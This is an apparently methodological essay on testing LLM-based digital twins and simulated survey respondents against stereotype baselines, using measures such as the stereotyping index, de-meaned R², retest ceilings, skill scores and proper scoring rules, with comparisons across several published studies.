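Prompted models make poor stereotype baselines partly because they exaggerate how much labels matter. Chen and colleagues measure this with a stereotyping index, which compares how much of the variation in answers a label explains among simulated people and among real ones:

stereotyping index = η² in the model's answers − η² in real people's answers

A positive index means the label predicts the model's answers better than it predicts real people's answers. In the GSS, political views explained about 10% of the variance in real attitudes to gender roles and 60% to 69% in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, they explained about 1.5% of the variance in real answers and up to 67% in the models' answers.

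Those are extreme cases. Across all combinations of question and label, Sonnet's median index was between +0.08 and +0.11 in both surveys, and the other models' reliable medians ranged from +0.03 to +0.14. Sonnet exaggerated more than Haiku, a smaller and less capable model.

A high index can arise for two reasons, and only one of them makes a baseline inaccurate. Suppose that 60% of party A and 40% of party B say yes to a question, and the parties are equally large. Party then explains 4% of the variance. The best exact-match prediction from party is "yes" for everyone in A and "no" for everyone in B. A model that gives those answers exaggerates the difference between the parties, with an η² of 100% and an index of +0.96, but no predictor that uses party alone could be more accurate.

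The harmful kind of exaggeration is getting the group averages wrong. Suppose a model puts support at 80% in party A and 20% in party B. Counting yes as 1 and no as 0, the average squared errors are:

| Predictor | Prediction for party A and party B | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted partisan baseline | 60% and 40% | 0.240 |
| Item mean | 50% and 50% | 0.250 |
| Prompted stereotype | 80% and 20% | 0.280 |

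If a twin given a full interview scores 0.245, its developer can report a clear improvement over the same model given only labels, even though the twin does worse than a two-line table of party averages. The whole reported gain comes from exaggeration in the labels-only prompt, and a twin could achieve it just by predicting more moderate answers for everyone.

A prompted stereotype with the correct overall average has a larger squared error than the item mean once it more than doubles the real difference between a group and that mean. If the group's true distance from the item mean is *d* and the model predicts *c* × *d*, the model's squared error exceeds the fitted baseline's by (*c* − 1)²*d*², and the item mean's error exceeds it by *d*².

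Some models come close to that point. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, the simulated gap between Democrats and Republicans was 1.39 to 2.23 times the real one, and party explained a share of the variance 2.5 to 7.6 times as large as in human answers. Each simulated answer was drawn at random from the model's probabilities, so the inflated gap can't come from always choosing the likeliest answer.

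Answer format explains part of what Chen and colleagues found. Llama 70B's median index on the WVS fell from +0.136 with single answers to +0.054 with probabilities, while Sonnet's median barely changed.

Simulated group differences can be wrong in direction as well as size. Chen and colleagues compared which group was most likely to give a high answer, and Sonnet's single answers pointed to a different group from the human data in 50% of GSS comparisons and 72% of WVS ones. An error like this matters little when the real groups barely differ, but simulating a large difference between them matters more. For example, on whether government should take more responsibility for providing for people, real education groups differed by under 5 points and the simulated ones by 74.

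All this makes the labels-only prompt a weak baseline, so failing to beat it is more serious. Peng and colleagues' twins were no more accurate with a full record than the same model with demographics, so they may have failed to beat a weak baseline.

### Stereotypes that are too weak

Other models barely use the labels. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) tested two small open models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, on 42 questions from the European Social Survey, with 685 people in each of 30 countries. The profiles drew on 20 variables, including income, education and left–right position.

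Within countries, the median correlation between simulated and real answers was never above 0.028, while a regression on only five demographic variables reached 0.210. These correlations correspond to less than 0.1% and about 4% of variance explained. The demographic labels therefore carried little information about people's answers, and the models' simulations captured almost none of it. A twin could achieve a correlation several times higher than these prompted stereotypes and still predict worse than the regression.

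Country was the only label that clearly changed the answers. Adding the country's name to age and gender raised Qwen's median correlation with real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52. Even then, the simulated averages had only about a quarter of the spread of the real ones. Within each country, the simulated answers varied about 0.6 times as much as real people's, and in a repeated run 95% of that variation was random. Wang doesn't compute the stereotyping index, but these figures suggest that the labels affect the answers too little.

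That seems to contradict Chen and colleagues, who found that models gave country too much weight. Model size probably explains part of the difference. Llama 3.1-8B appears in both studies, and it had the lowest WVS index for single answers (+0.030) of Chen's four models.

The answer scales may explain some of the rest. Wang's main prompts gave most scales as bare numbers, whereas Chen's explained the numbers. Qwen ranked the countries backwards on 10 of the 13 questions where a higher number meant less of what the question asked about. When Wang named the ends of the scale in words, the reversal disappeared overall, and the correlation within countries rose from 0.010 to 0.079 on the 22 questions in that experiment. A labels-only prompt can therefore be a weak baseline because the model misread the scale.

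### Pew's synthetic panel

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, tested a much richer set-up in 2026. It built digital twins of several thousand members of its survey panel and had Claude Opus 4.6 answer three recent surveys in their place. Each twin had a long demographic profile, 71 answers from an earlier survey and a short commentary on the person written by GPT-5.1.

The twins therefore had records as well as labels. The published results compare group percentages, not each twin with its human, so they can't show a gain over a stereotype baseline, though they do show how a current model portrays groups even when it has a record.

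Across the three surveys, the synthetic percentages differed from the real ones by an average of 12 points. The error was 16 points for Republicans and 15 for Black adults. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith (2026) singles out both groups as ones the synthetic responses represent poorly.

Many of the errors turned a common view into a nearly universal one:

| Group and view | Real people | Twins |
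|---|---|---|
| Democrats: billionaires are bad for the country | 45% | 86% |
| Republicans: favourable view of Israel | 58% | 95% |
| Hispanic adults: likely to follow the World Cup | 42% | 97% |
| Hispanic adults: teaching Spanish in schools is extremely important | 32% | 72% |

Pew doesn't report a stereotyping index, but its percentages allow a rough calculation. Among Republicans, 14% of real people and 9% of twins said that billionaires were bad for the country. If the two parties are equally large, party explains about 12% of the variance in real people's answers and 59% in the twins', for an index of about +0.48. A twin could be more accurate than the World Cup stereotype by predicting less interest for every Hispanic adult, without using any information specific to a particular woman.

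Opus exaggerated how much a group leans to one side but often understated how strongly its members feel. Among Democrats, for example, 44% of real people had a very unfavourable view of Israel, compared with 9% of the twins. Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026) reports that the twins also left at least one answer unused on 47% of questions, which never happened in the human surveys.

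A prompted stereotype depends on which model produces it. Pew Research Center ran one of the surveys with both Opus and GPT-5.1, using 6,700 twins for each. Among real Republicans, 74% had a favourable view of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Among Republican twins, 85% of Opus's viewed him favourably, while 63% of GPT-5.1's viewed him unfavourably. The overall errors were fairly close, at 11.4 and 13.3 points. If the baseline is a prompted stereotype, a developer can make it easier to beat by choosing another model.

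### Questions nobody has answered

A developer might say that this contest is rigged. A fitted baseline has seen thousands of human answers to the very question under test, and the language model hasn't. (It may have met published results from old surveys in training, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, but nobody can count on that.)

The objection is sound if the developer claims that a model can replace a survey nobody has run, because without the survey there would be no table. If the developer claims instead that a twin represents a particular person, the comparison is fair. The baseline then measures how much of the score comes from group membership, and the tester should use the most accurate measurement available, wherever the data come from.

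A tester can also give the model the same advantage, either by including the group's real percentages in the prompt along with the person's record or by correcting the model's predictions using data from the people in the fitting half. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas*, a correction within each party removed the excess party gap, as it must by construction, but the answers to different questions still didn't correlate as they do among real people. If a twin loses to the baseline even after such a correction, the loss can't be explained by the model not knowing the averages.

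For a new question, the best solution is a small poll. With 100 respondents from each party, the standard error of a party average is at most 5 points. In the earlier 60–40 example, this sampling error adds about 0.0025, or 1%, to a squared error of 0.240. A couple of hundred interviews are therefore enough to achieve almost all of a partisan baseline's accuracy. A baseline that uses the fuller set of labels needs a larger sample.

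When even a small poll is impossible, answers from similar people can help build a baseline. Wang predicted each country's average from its neighbours, using no answers from the country itself. These predictions typically missed by 5.6% of the scale's length, compared with 18% for Qwen, and were closer than Qwen's on 41 of the 42 questions. Within one country, a tester could estimate the party gap on a new question from the gaps on similar questions that people have already answered. For legislators, the party's position gives a baseline without a poll.

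Old answers to the same question are a less reliable basis for a baseline, particularly on topics in the news. According to Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026), approval of Donald Trump among Republicans was 84% at the start of his second term, 72% in January 2026 and 69% in April. A table from the start of the term would have overestimated April approval by 15 points, and one from January by 3. The twins' estimate was 88% in both January and April.

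A labels-only prompt is the last resort. The tester should try several models and wordings on questions with known answers and keep the combination that predicts best. If it typically predicts party gaps twice as large as the real ones, the tester can halve its predicted gaps on the new questions. This correction may not carry over to an unfamiliar subject, so if a twin beats this baseline, the result is provisional until someone asks real people the question.

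## Choosing a score that separates the person from the group

The choice of score can decide whether a model appears to beat its baselines. Several common scores mainly measure how accurately a predictor estimates the average answer to each question. On those scores, a model that predicts exactly how people differ from one another can do worse than one that predicts the same answer for everyone.

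### Three scores on one small table

Four invented people rate their support for three policies from 0 to 100.

| | Publish hospital waiting times | Raise the petrol tax | Ban Sunday trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann (party A) | 95 | 55 | 45 |
| Beth (party A) | 85 | 85 | 25 |
| Carl (party B) | 85 | 45 | 5 |
| Dora (party B) | 75 | 15 | 25 |
| Item mean | 85 | 50 | 25 |
| Average of party A | 90 | 70 | 35 |
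| Average of party B | 80 | 30 | 15 |

Suppose digital twins of the four people predict all the differences between them correctly but get the overall level of support wrong. Their predictions are 20 points too low on waiting times, 15 too high on the petrol tax and 20 too high on Sunday trading. Accuracy here is 100 minus the average distance between prediction and answer.

| Predictor | Accuracy | Correlation across questions (average over people) | Correlation across people (average over questions) |
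|---|---|---|---|
| Item mean | 88.3 | 0.90 | None, since its predictions never vary |
| Partisan baseline | 90.0 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Twin | 81.7 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

The correlation across questions is computed for one person at a time and measures whether she gives higher answers where the predictor expected them. All four people prefer published waiting times to a Sunday trading ban, so anyone who knows how popular the two policies are gets a high correlation for everybody. The correlation across people is computed for one question at a time and measures whether the people with higher predictions gave higher answers, so knowing the question's mean answer does not raise it.

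Digital twins of real people show the same contrast. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026), several language models answered 17 tasks as real survey participants. Accuracy was between 67.8% and 72.0%, and correlations across questions were medium to large. But correlations across people were mostly below 0.30, and on about half the tasks they were no higher than random predictions could produce. In a later experiment, correcting the average prediction for each question almost eliminated the errors in average personality scores but barely changed the correlations across people.

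Ahn and colleagues correlated the answers of 1,567 people with those of their twins across questions. The correlation averaged 0.350 for the twins and 0.415 when the item mean was used instead. They also explain why two teams reached opposite verdicts on the same twins. The team that built the twins measured accuracy and was encouraged, while Peng, Gui and colleagues measured correlations across people and found that the twins' answers barely reflected the differences between participants.

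### Cronbach's components

Psychologists met this problem long before language models, when they studied how well one person can predict another's answers to a questionnaire. Cronbach (1954), in *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*, an early version of an article he published in 1955, showed that a judge's average squared error is the sum of four parts:

- Elevation is the error in the overall level of the judge's predictions, across all people and questions.
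- Differential elevation is the error about which people give higher answers in general.
- Stereotype accuracy is the error about which questions get higher answers in general.
- Differential accuracy is the error that remains, about how a particular person answers a particular question.

All four are errors, so low values are good, even for the two called "accuracy". Cronbach's "stereotype" is the average answer to each item across everyone being judged, regardless of party or religion, so good stereotype accuracy in his sense means knowing those averages.

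For the invented table, the parts are:

| Predictor | Elevation | Differential elevation | Stereotype accuracy | Differential accuracy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item mean | 0 | 142 | 0 | 150 | 292 |
| Partisan baseline | 0 | 6 | 0 | 111 | 117 |
| Twin | 25 | 0 | 317 | 0 | 342 |

The totals don't show that the twin's errors all concern the questions while the item mean's errors all concern the people. Cronbach's method does separate these errors, but it only separates the person from the average of everyone, not from her group. The partisan baseline uses no information about a person except party, yet it does much better than the item mean on both components that concern people.

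Cronbach also showed that a judge should differentiate less between people when the evidence about them is weak. He cites a study by Gage in which judges predicted a stranger's answers better by describing the typical member of his group than by trying to describe him as an individual.

*The Cost of Forming More Accurate Impressions* describes a related trade-off. Its underlying model of judgement predicts that people who try hard to be accurate will capture more of what is unique about a person and less of what she shares with the average person. A twin given a long record of a person might show the same trade-off.

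Later personality researchers turned Cronbach's distinction into a routine correction. Furr (2008) points out in *A Framework for Profile Similarity* that the similarity between two people's profiles depends partly on how normal each profile is. Most people resemble the average person, so they also resemble one another. *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?* applies the point to judges, who can seem to understand a stranger just by knowing what people are typically like. To correct for this, researchers subtract the average profile from each person's profile and compare what is left, called the distinctive profile.

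### Subtracting the item mean

Ahn and colleagues apply this correction to language models. They put all answers on a scale from 0 to 100 and subtract the human item mean from both the answer and the prediction:

*d*(*i*, *q*) = answer(*i*, *q*) − item mean(*q*)

*p*(*i*, *q*) = prediction(*i*, *q*) − item mean(*q*)

de-meaned R² = (correlation between *d* and *p* over all people and questions)²

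A predictor that gives everyone the same answer to a question can't score above zero. Ahn and colleagues computed the measure for predictions from four existing projects. Two used the same pool of American participants, one for a long survey (Twin-2K-500) and the other for a set of new experiments (the Megastudy). The third used the ANES voter survey, and the fourth (SocSci210) collected 210 social science experiments and used 40 of them as the test.

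| Dataset and model | De-meaned R² | Model's accuracy | Item mean's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megastudy, GPT-4.1 | 4.44% | 75.8 | 76.9 |
| Twin-2K-500, GPT-4.1-mini | 5.28% | 72.7 | 75.6 |
| ANES, GPT-3 | 10.77% | 75.3 | 76.6 |
| SocSci210, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-14B | 1.83% | 71.4 | 73.3 |

(Accuracy is defined differently in different rows, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.)

The scores are small but higher than chance would produce. When Ahn and colleagues reassigned each Megastudy participant's predictions to someone else 10,000 times, de-meaned R² never exceeded 0.036%.

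They also varied how much information the model received about each participant. For GPT-4.1 in the Megastudy, de-meaned R² was 0.10% with an empty persona, 2.19% with demographics and 4.44% with a full persona. The full persona added personality measures, cognitive tests and economic preferences from earlier surveys, and was about 17 times as long as the demographic one. With full personas, four other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored between 2.19% and 3.44%. Newer models have since replaced all of these and may do better.

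The full persona held more information than GPT-4.1 extracted from it, so the language models' low scores don't come only from uninformative records. Ahn and colleagues trained a ridge regression (a linear regression that keeps its coefficients small to avoid overfitting) on the same records and on other participants' answers to the target question. It scored 9.00% in the Megastudy and 15.35% in Twin-2K-500, two to three times the language models' scores. Ahn and colleagues treat the regression as a reference and not as a competitor because it had access to human answers to the question and the language models didn't.

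De-meaned R² is a squared correlation, and squaring removes the sign, so predictions that were consistently backwards would also get a positive score. It also ignores the size of the predicted differences, so a model can have a positive de-meaned R² and still be less accurate than the item mean. Because the measure pools all the questions, the ones with the widest spread count most. Without the common 0–100 scale, the Twin-2K-500 figure falls from 5.28% to 0.91%.

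The score also falls when a model misjudges the average answer to a question. In the invented table, the twin's de-meaned R² is only 48%, because subtracting the human item mean doesn't remove its errors of 15 to 20 points. Subtracting the twin's own average prediction for each question would raise the score to 100%. The same change raised GPT-4.1's Megastudy score only from 4.44% to 5.70%, so wrong averages explain only a small part of its low score.

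### The retest ceiling

A de-meaned R² of 5% would be impressive if people answered nearly at random, but poor if they always gave the same answers when asked again. Twin-2K-500 can show which is closer to the truth because it asked the same people 49 questions twice, typically about four weeks apart.

If the noise on one occasion is unrelated to the noise on the other, a person's two deviations from the item mean share only their stable part, so:

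retest correlation = stable variance ÷ (stable variance + noise variance)

The retest correlation was 0.612, so about 61.2% of the variance in deviations was stable. That is the highest de-meaned R² any predictor could be expected to reach. The twins' de-meaned R² of 5.28% is about 9% of that maximum.

Ahn and colleagues then divide the stable variance in two. The person signal is a person's tendency to give higher or lower answers in general, and it made up 6.4 of the 61.2 percentage points. The person-by-item signal is how the person's answers to particular questions differ from that tendency, and it made up the other 54.8 points. The twins recovered about a third of the person signal but only a tenth of the person-by-item signal, while people's own earlier answers recovered 88% and 58%.

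People's consistency varies by subject. Stable differences made up about 75% of the variance when participants gave their own views on ten policies, but only about 52% on the 29 questions outside that task. In the survey that Lauderdale and colleagues analysed, instability alone made up 45% of the variance in policy opinions. A ceiling taken from other questions can therefore be badly wrong. The time between the first and second surveys also matters, because people may remember their answers after a few days, and some will have changed their minds after a year.

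A person's earlier answer is not itself the ceiling, because it contains noise of its own. With 61.2% of the variance stable, the expected squared errors are:

| Prediction of a person's later answer | Squared error, as a share of the item mean's |
|---|---|
| Item mean | 100% |
| Her earlier answer | 78% |
| Her earlier answer, moved 39% of the way towards the item mean | 63% |
| Her stable view, without noise | 39% |

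Repeating what somebody said a month ago is only moderately more accurate than predicting the item mean. Developers who report a twin's accuracy as a percentage of people's own consistency are therefore using an easy standard. In Twin-2K-500, the language model reached 89.0% of people's accuracy in reproducing their own answers, less than the 92.6% reached by the item mean.

### What fine-tuning changed

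Fine-tuning on human answers made the twins as a group more like a real population, but it did not make them represent individuals better. In the Megastudy, untuned GPT-4.1's answers to a typical question had 63% of the spread of human answers, and fine-tuning raised this to 93%. But the person-by-item signal that the model recovered fell from 4.31 to 1.71 percentage points of the variance. In Twin-2K-500, fine-tuning GPT-4.1-mini reduced this signal from 5.67 points to 0.52. A tester who compared only the distributions of answers would have judged the Megastudy result an improvement.

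One fine-tuned SocSci210 model had a de-meaned R² of 7.57% on the studies in its training data but 0.73% on new ones, below the 1.77% that an untuned GPT-4o-mini scored on them. Fine-tuned models therefore need to be tested on questions from studies they haven't seen.

### Subtracting the group's average as well

De-meaned R² removes what everybody shares, but stereotypes can still score well on it. In the invented table, the partisan baseline has a de-meaned R² of 60%, higher than the twin's 48%, although its predictions for Ann and Beth are identical.

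The real results have the same ambiguity. With demographics alone, GPT-4.1 scored 2.19%, about half of its best score. Demographics helped it recover 3.11 points of person-by-item signal and none of the person signal, which makes sense if demographic labels mostly raise answers to some questions and lower answers to others.

The highest de-meaned R² of the four datasets, 10.77% in ANES, came mainly from two questions, on the respondent's ideology (21.42%) and party (18.75%). The figure for patriotism was 0.05%. GPT-3 had mostly predicted which political side people were on. Similarly, in Twin-2K-500, the model recovered 13.4 points of person-by-item signal on people's own policy views, where one would expect party to help most, and 0.4 points on the 29 questions outside the policy task.

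To remove the stereotype, a tester can subtract group averages instead of item means:

personal part of the answer = answer(*i*, *q*) − average answer of group *g* to *q*

personal part of the prediction = prediction(*i*, *q*) − model's average prediction for group *g* on *q*

The correlation between these two parts shows whether the model distinguishes members of the same group. In the invented table, the partisan baseline has no personal part, while the twin's correlation is 1.00.

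Relationship researchers already do something similar. In *Trait emotion regulation similarity and well-being*, Eldesouky, Gross and English (2025) measured how similarly the partners in 254 couples handled their emotions. Before correlating the partners' profiles, they subtracted averages computed separately for men and women, so that a couple wouldn't look alike just because he was a typical man and she a typical woman. *Similarity and Positivity of Personality Profiles Consistently Predict Relationship Satisfaction in Dyads* says such corrections are commonly recommended, for leaders and followers as well as for men and women.

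The group average in this correlation must include the person's own answer, although a baseline must leave it out. If a tester leaves it out here, Ann's group average on waiting times becomes Beth's 85, and Beth's becomes Ann's 95. A stereotype that predicts 90 for both women is then 5 points above the average for Ann and 5 below it for Beth, while their actual answers are 10 above and 10 below. These differences correlate perfectly, so the stereotype appears to distinguish the keener woman, but only because the tester subtracted a different number for each. Subtracting the model's own group averages from its predictions also prevents this.

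With many labels, groups become too small for reliable averages. A regression can do the same job, using the predictions of the fitted stereotype baseline:

answer(*i*, *q*) = constant(*q*) + *b* × baseline prediction(*i*, *q*) + *c* × model prediction(*i*, *q*) + error

If adding the model's prediction to the regression raises R² on people who weren't used to fit it, the prediction contains information the baseline lacks. This is an easier test than beating the baseline, because the regression corrects exaggerated or mistaken averages in the model's predictions. A tester should report both results. If a model passes the regression test but predicts less accurately than the baseline, its predictions contain information about individuals but need correcting.

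The ceiling also has to be lower, because the group's share of the variance is stable and removing it leaves a less stable remainder. If labels explain a share *g* of the variance around item means and the retest correlation is *r*, the ceiling for the remainder is (*r* − *g*)/(1 − *g*). For policy views with *r* at 0.75 and labels explaining 20% of the variance, the ceiling is 0.69.

### Turning the gain into a skill score

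A gain of three points means little until one knows how many points were available. A skill score expresses the gain as a share of the possible gain:

skill = (model's score − baseline's score) ÷ (ceiling − baseline's score)

A score of 0 means the model matches the baseline, 1 means it reaches the ceiling, and a negative score means it does worse than the baseline.

In the first section's example, the majority of the invented woman's party matched her on 75 of 100 yes/no questions, and the model matched her on 78. Suppose people like her repeat 85% of their answers when asked again. If she gives her settled answer with the same probability *s* on every question, two answers agree with probability *s*² + (1 − *s*)². Setting this to 0.85 gives *s* ≈ 0.92, so a model that always predicted her settled answer would match about 92 answers. If she is instead certain about some questions and answers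 yes or no at random on the rest, the best a model could expect is 85 matches. The model's 3 extra matches are therefore between 3/17 and 3/10 of the possible improvement over the party baseline, which is a skill of 18% to 30%.

In the Twin-2K-500 results, the language model's accuracy was 72.65, the item mean's was 75.56, and people's own retest accuracy was 81.63. The model reached 89% of retest accuracy when measured from zero, but its skill was −48% when measured from the item mean. Its skill would be even lower against a stronger stereotype baseline.

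When the baseline is close to the ceiling, the skill score's denominator is small, so small changes in the gain cause large changes in the score. A tester should therefore sum the gains and the possible gains over all the questions before dividing, rather than averaging per-question skill scores.

### Scoring probabilities

Exact-match accuracy treats a model that gives a 51% chance of "yes" the same as one that gives 99%. Asking for probabilities keeps that information, but the tester then needs a proper scoring rule, which is one that gives the best expected score to the true probability. Suppose the true chance that a person says yes is 70%. The expected penalties are:

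| Stated chance of yes | Absolute error | Squared error (Brier score) | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 | Infinite |

Squared error (the Brier score) and the logarithmic score (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual answer) are both proper. Absolute error isn't, because its expected value is lowest when a model assigns certainty to one answer, even if the answer is uncertain. It therefore favours the exaggerated group differences that prompted models tend to produce. The Brier score is usually easier to work with than the logarithmic score, which penalizes false certainty so heavily that one confident mistake can ruin an otherwise good result.

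Absolute error also affects the choice of baseline on longer scales, because the constant guess that minimises it is the median answer, not the mean. The item mean beat the models in all four datasets, but the item median would probably have been harder to beat.

If a model gives only single answers, sampling them at random adds noise. In the Megastudy, GPT-4.1 with a full persona scored 4.44% when it always gave its most likely output and 3.05% at the default setting, which includes some randomness. Averaging several answers to the same question reduces this drop in score.

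### Intervals around the gain

A test with 200 people and 40 questions has 8,000 answers, but they aren't independent, because a twin that represents one person poorly is likely to get many of that person's answers wrong. Even a correlation of 0.05 between errors on the same person makes the true margin of error about 1.7 times as wide as one calculated as if the answers were independent.

Resampling by person deals with this. The tester draws 200 people at random from the 200 with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and keeps all of each person's answers. She computes the difference between the model's score and the baseline's score on that draw, then repeats this a few thousand times. The range spanned by the middle 95% of the differences is the interval for the gain.

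It matters that both scores are computed on the same sample because some people are hard for any method to predict. Suppose the model's accuracy and the baseline's accuracy each vary between people with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the two have a correlation of 0.8. For a gain of 1.5 points among 200 people, the paired interval runs from 0.6 to 2.4. If the tester treated the scores as coming from separate samples, the interval would run from −0.5 to 3.5, and the tester would miss a real gain because the interval includes zero.

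Ahn and colleagues resample by person in this way. Moving from an empty persona to demographics raised de-meaned R² by between 1.83 and 2.33 points, and moving from a psychological summary to the full persona raised it by between 1.65 and 2.27.

Such intervals apply to new people answering the same questions. To support a claim about new questions, the tester has to resample the questions too. The large gap between policy views and everything else in Twin-2K-500 shows how much the choice of questions matters.

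### Scoring departures without rewarding contradiction

A stereotype is wrong on exactly the questions where a person departs from her group. If those questions are yes/no, a model's score on them alone can't show whether it represents her, because a predictor that always contradicts the stereotype would get every one right without any information about her.

The woman with 25 departures in 100 answers is an example of the problem. A model could have matched her on 78 questions in two ways, as the cautious twin or as the bold twin.

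| Predictor | Right on 25 departures | Right on 75 conforming answers | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party majority | 0 | 75 | 75 |
| Always contradicts the party | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Coin toss (on average) | 12.5 | 37.5 | 50 |
| Cautious twin | 3 | 75 | 78 |
| Bold twin | 10 | 68 | 78 |

A coin toss beats both twins on departures alone. A fair score also counts the conforming answers that a model gets wrong by predicting a departure. The gain over the baseline already includes these mistakes, because each one cancels out one correctly predicted departure.

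To compare how well models recognise departures, a tester can take the share of departures a model predicts correctly and subtract the share of conforming answers it gets wrong. The party majority, the contrarian and the coin toss all score zero. The cautious twin scores 12% and the bold one 31%, although their accuracy is the same. Which twin is better depends on its use. For a political delegate, wrongly breaking with the party on seven votes may be worse than missing seven more of its owner's dissents.

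Scales with more than two options reduce the problem but don't remove it. If a group's average is 90 out of 100, nearly every answer far from the average is below it, so predicting 60 for everyone improves the score on those answers and worsens it on the rest.

Some departures are just noise. Suppose the woman's settled views differ from her party's on 20 questions and she gives her settled answer 92% of the time. She will show about 25 departures, of which 18 reflect her views and 6 or 7 are slips. A model with perfect knowledge of her would appear to miss a quarter of her departures. If people have answered twice, the tester can use the first set of answers to identify departures and the second to score the model, so that slips in the first set don't count against it. A contrarian would still do well on those questions, so the conforming answers have to stay in the score.

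## Tests on people who gave interviews or hundreds of answers

Four large projects have built digital twins of private people and compared the twins' answers with the people's own. In one, a two-hour interview made a model nine percentage points more accurate than the same model given only labels. In another, the gain from more than 500 survey answers was 0.2 points. Most of the difference between the two gains seems to come from how closely each record covered the test questions.

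For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The script covered their life stories, health, money, encounters with the police and political views, and the average participant spoke about 6,500 words. Everyone then answered the GSS questions, took a personality test and played several economic games, and repeated these tasks two weeks later. The first version of the paper, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, used GPT-4o. A 2026 revision repeats the test with Claude Opus 5.5.

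*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) used questionnaires instead. Over three sessions, 2,058 Americans answered 500 questions about their demographics, personality, reasoning ability and economic preferences. A fourth session repeated 88 of the questions to measure how consistently people answered. The twins had to predict the answers to these 88, which came from classic experiments on errors of judgement and from a study of whether people would buy 40 products at given prices. Peng and colleagues later invited the same people to 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to misinformation, and 1,784 took part.

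Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey. They set aside 38 demographic items as labels, drew 183 of the remaining questions at random for the test, and gave three open models the answers to the other 728.

| Test | Record | Questions to predict | Accuracy, labels only | Accuracy with the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, Opus 5.5 | Two-hour interview | 150 from the GSS | 60.4% | 69.4% |
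| Toubia and colleagues | About 410 answers | 88 from classic experiments and a pricing study | Not tested | About 72% |
| Peng and colleagues, GPT-4.1 | More than 500 answers | 164 outcomes in 19 new studies | 74.6% | 74.8% |
| Kinzinger and Hartmann, average of three models | 728 answers | 183 from the same survey | 68.7% | 73.9% |

The GSS figures count only exact matches, while the other three tests give partial credit for near misses on a scale, so scores can be compared only within a row. Peng and colleagues report 72% for the Twin-2K-500 twins but no labels-only score to compare it with. Ahn and colleagues' item mean did better on the same data.

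### Gains over a fitted baseline

A labels-only prompt is a weak baseline. Park and colleagues also fitted predictors to other participants' answers to the same questions, so their results allow a stricter comparison.

| Predictor | Accuracy on 150 GSS questions |
|---|---|
| Random answer | 35% |
| Most common answer | 59.3% |
| Opus 5.5 with a paragraph the person wrote about herself | 59.7% |
| Opus 5.5 with labels only | 60.4% |
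| Fine-tuned Qwen with labels only | 62.2% |
| Opus 5.5 with the person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Opus 5.5 with the interview | 69.4% |
| Boosted trees with labels and other survey answers | 72.6% |
| Opus 5.5 with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen with the interview and other survey answers | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Opus with five labels (party, ideology, race, gender and age) was only a point more accurate than giving everybody the most common answer. The strongest stereotype baseline was the fine-tuned version of Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, which scored 62.2% with labels alone. Opus beat this baseline by 7.2 points with the interview and by 10.6 points with both the interview and survey answers. If the ceiling is how often people agree with their own earlier answers, those gains are 42% and 61% of the possible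 improvement.

The first version of the paper reported a normalised accuracy of 0.85, a figure that later papers widely quoted. Normalised accuracy is accuracy divided by people's agreement with themselves. In the revision, GPT-4o's interview twins score 0.83 on a shorter list of questions, compared with about 0.75 for the most common answer and about 0.78 for the fitted stereotype. In raw accuracy, the twins scored 65.6%, which was 3.4 points better than the fitted stereotype and 9.4 points better than GPT-4o with only labels. Most of that 9.4-point gap is therefore due to the weakness of the labels-only prompt, which scored 56.2%, worse than the most common answer.

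The fine-tuned model provides the best evidence that the records contain individual information. It scored 62.2% when it learned from labels and 75.2% when it learned from interviews and survey answers. Boosted trees, a conventional statistical method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, improved from 62.1% to 72.6% when they received people's other survey answers as well as labels. In both comparisons, the predictors with and without the record had learned from human answers to the same questions, so better knowledge of the average answers can't explain the gain.

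Some of the gain may still come from stereotyping with more labels. The interviewer asked directly about religion, education, marital status and income, none of which is among the five labels. Knowing that a woman is a devout Baptist makes it easier to guess her GSS answers, so a baseline with those labels would probably score above 62.2%. In the German panel, the record added about five points even to a prompt with 38 labels, which suggests that extra labels wouldn't remove the whole gain. But that baseline was a prompt, and a fitted baseline might have been harder to beat.

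Three of the paper's authors founded Simile, which sells simulations of human behaviour, and a fourth owns shares in it, although the study's design and data collection came before the company. Academics can apply for the survey answers and the twins' predictions to recompute the scores, but they can't apply for the interviews, so they can't build rival twins from the same transcripts.

### What the choice of score explains

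Peng and colleagues reached different conclusions about their own twins depending on the score.

| What GPT-4.1 received | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 labels | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, with no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The difference in accuracy between the full record and the labels is small enough to be chance (p = 0.37), but the correlation rose by about a third. (The model could achieve a small correlation without any personal information because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question.)

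Like the invented twins in the previous section, these twins could rank people correctly and still get the level of their answers wrong. The clearest case was a question about feeling a lack of control. The correlation rose from 0.105 with labels to 0.555 with the full record, but accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907.

Across the 19 studies, even predictions corrected for level and spread would explain only 3.9% of the variance with the full record and 2.1% with labels. Using the full record instead of labels would therefore reduce the typical error by only about 1%.

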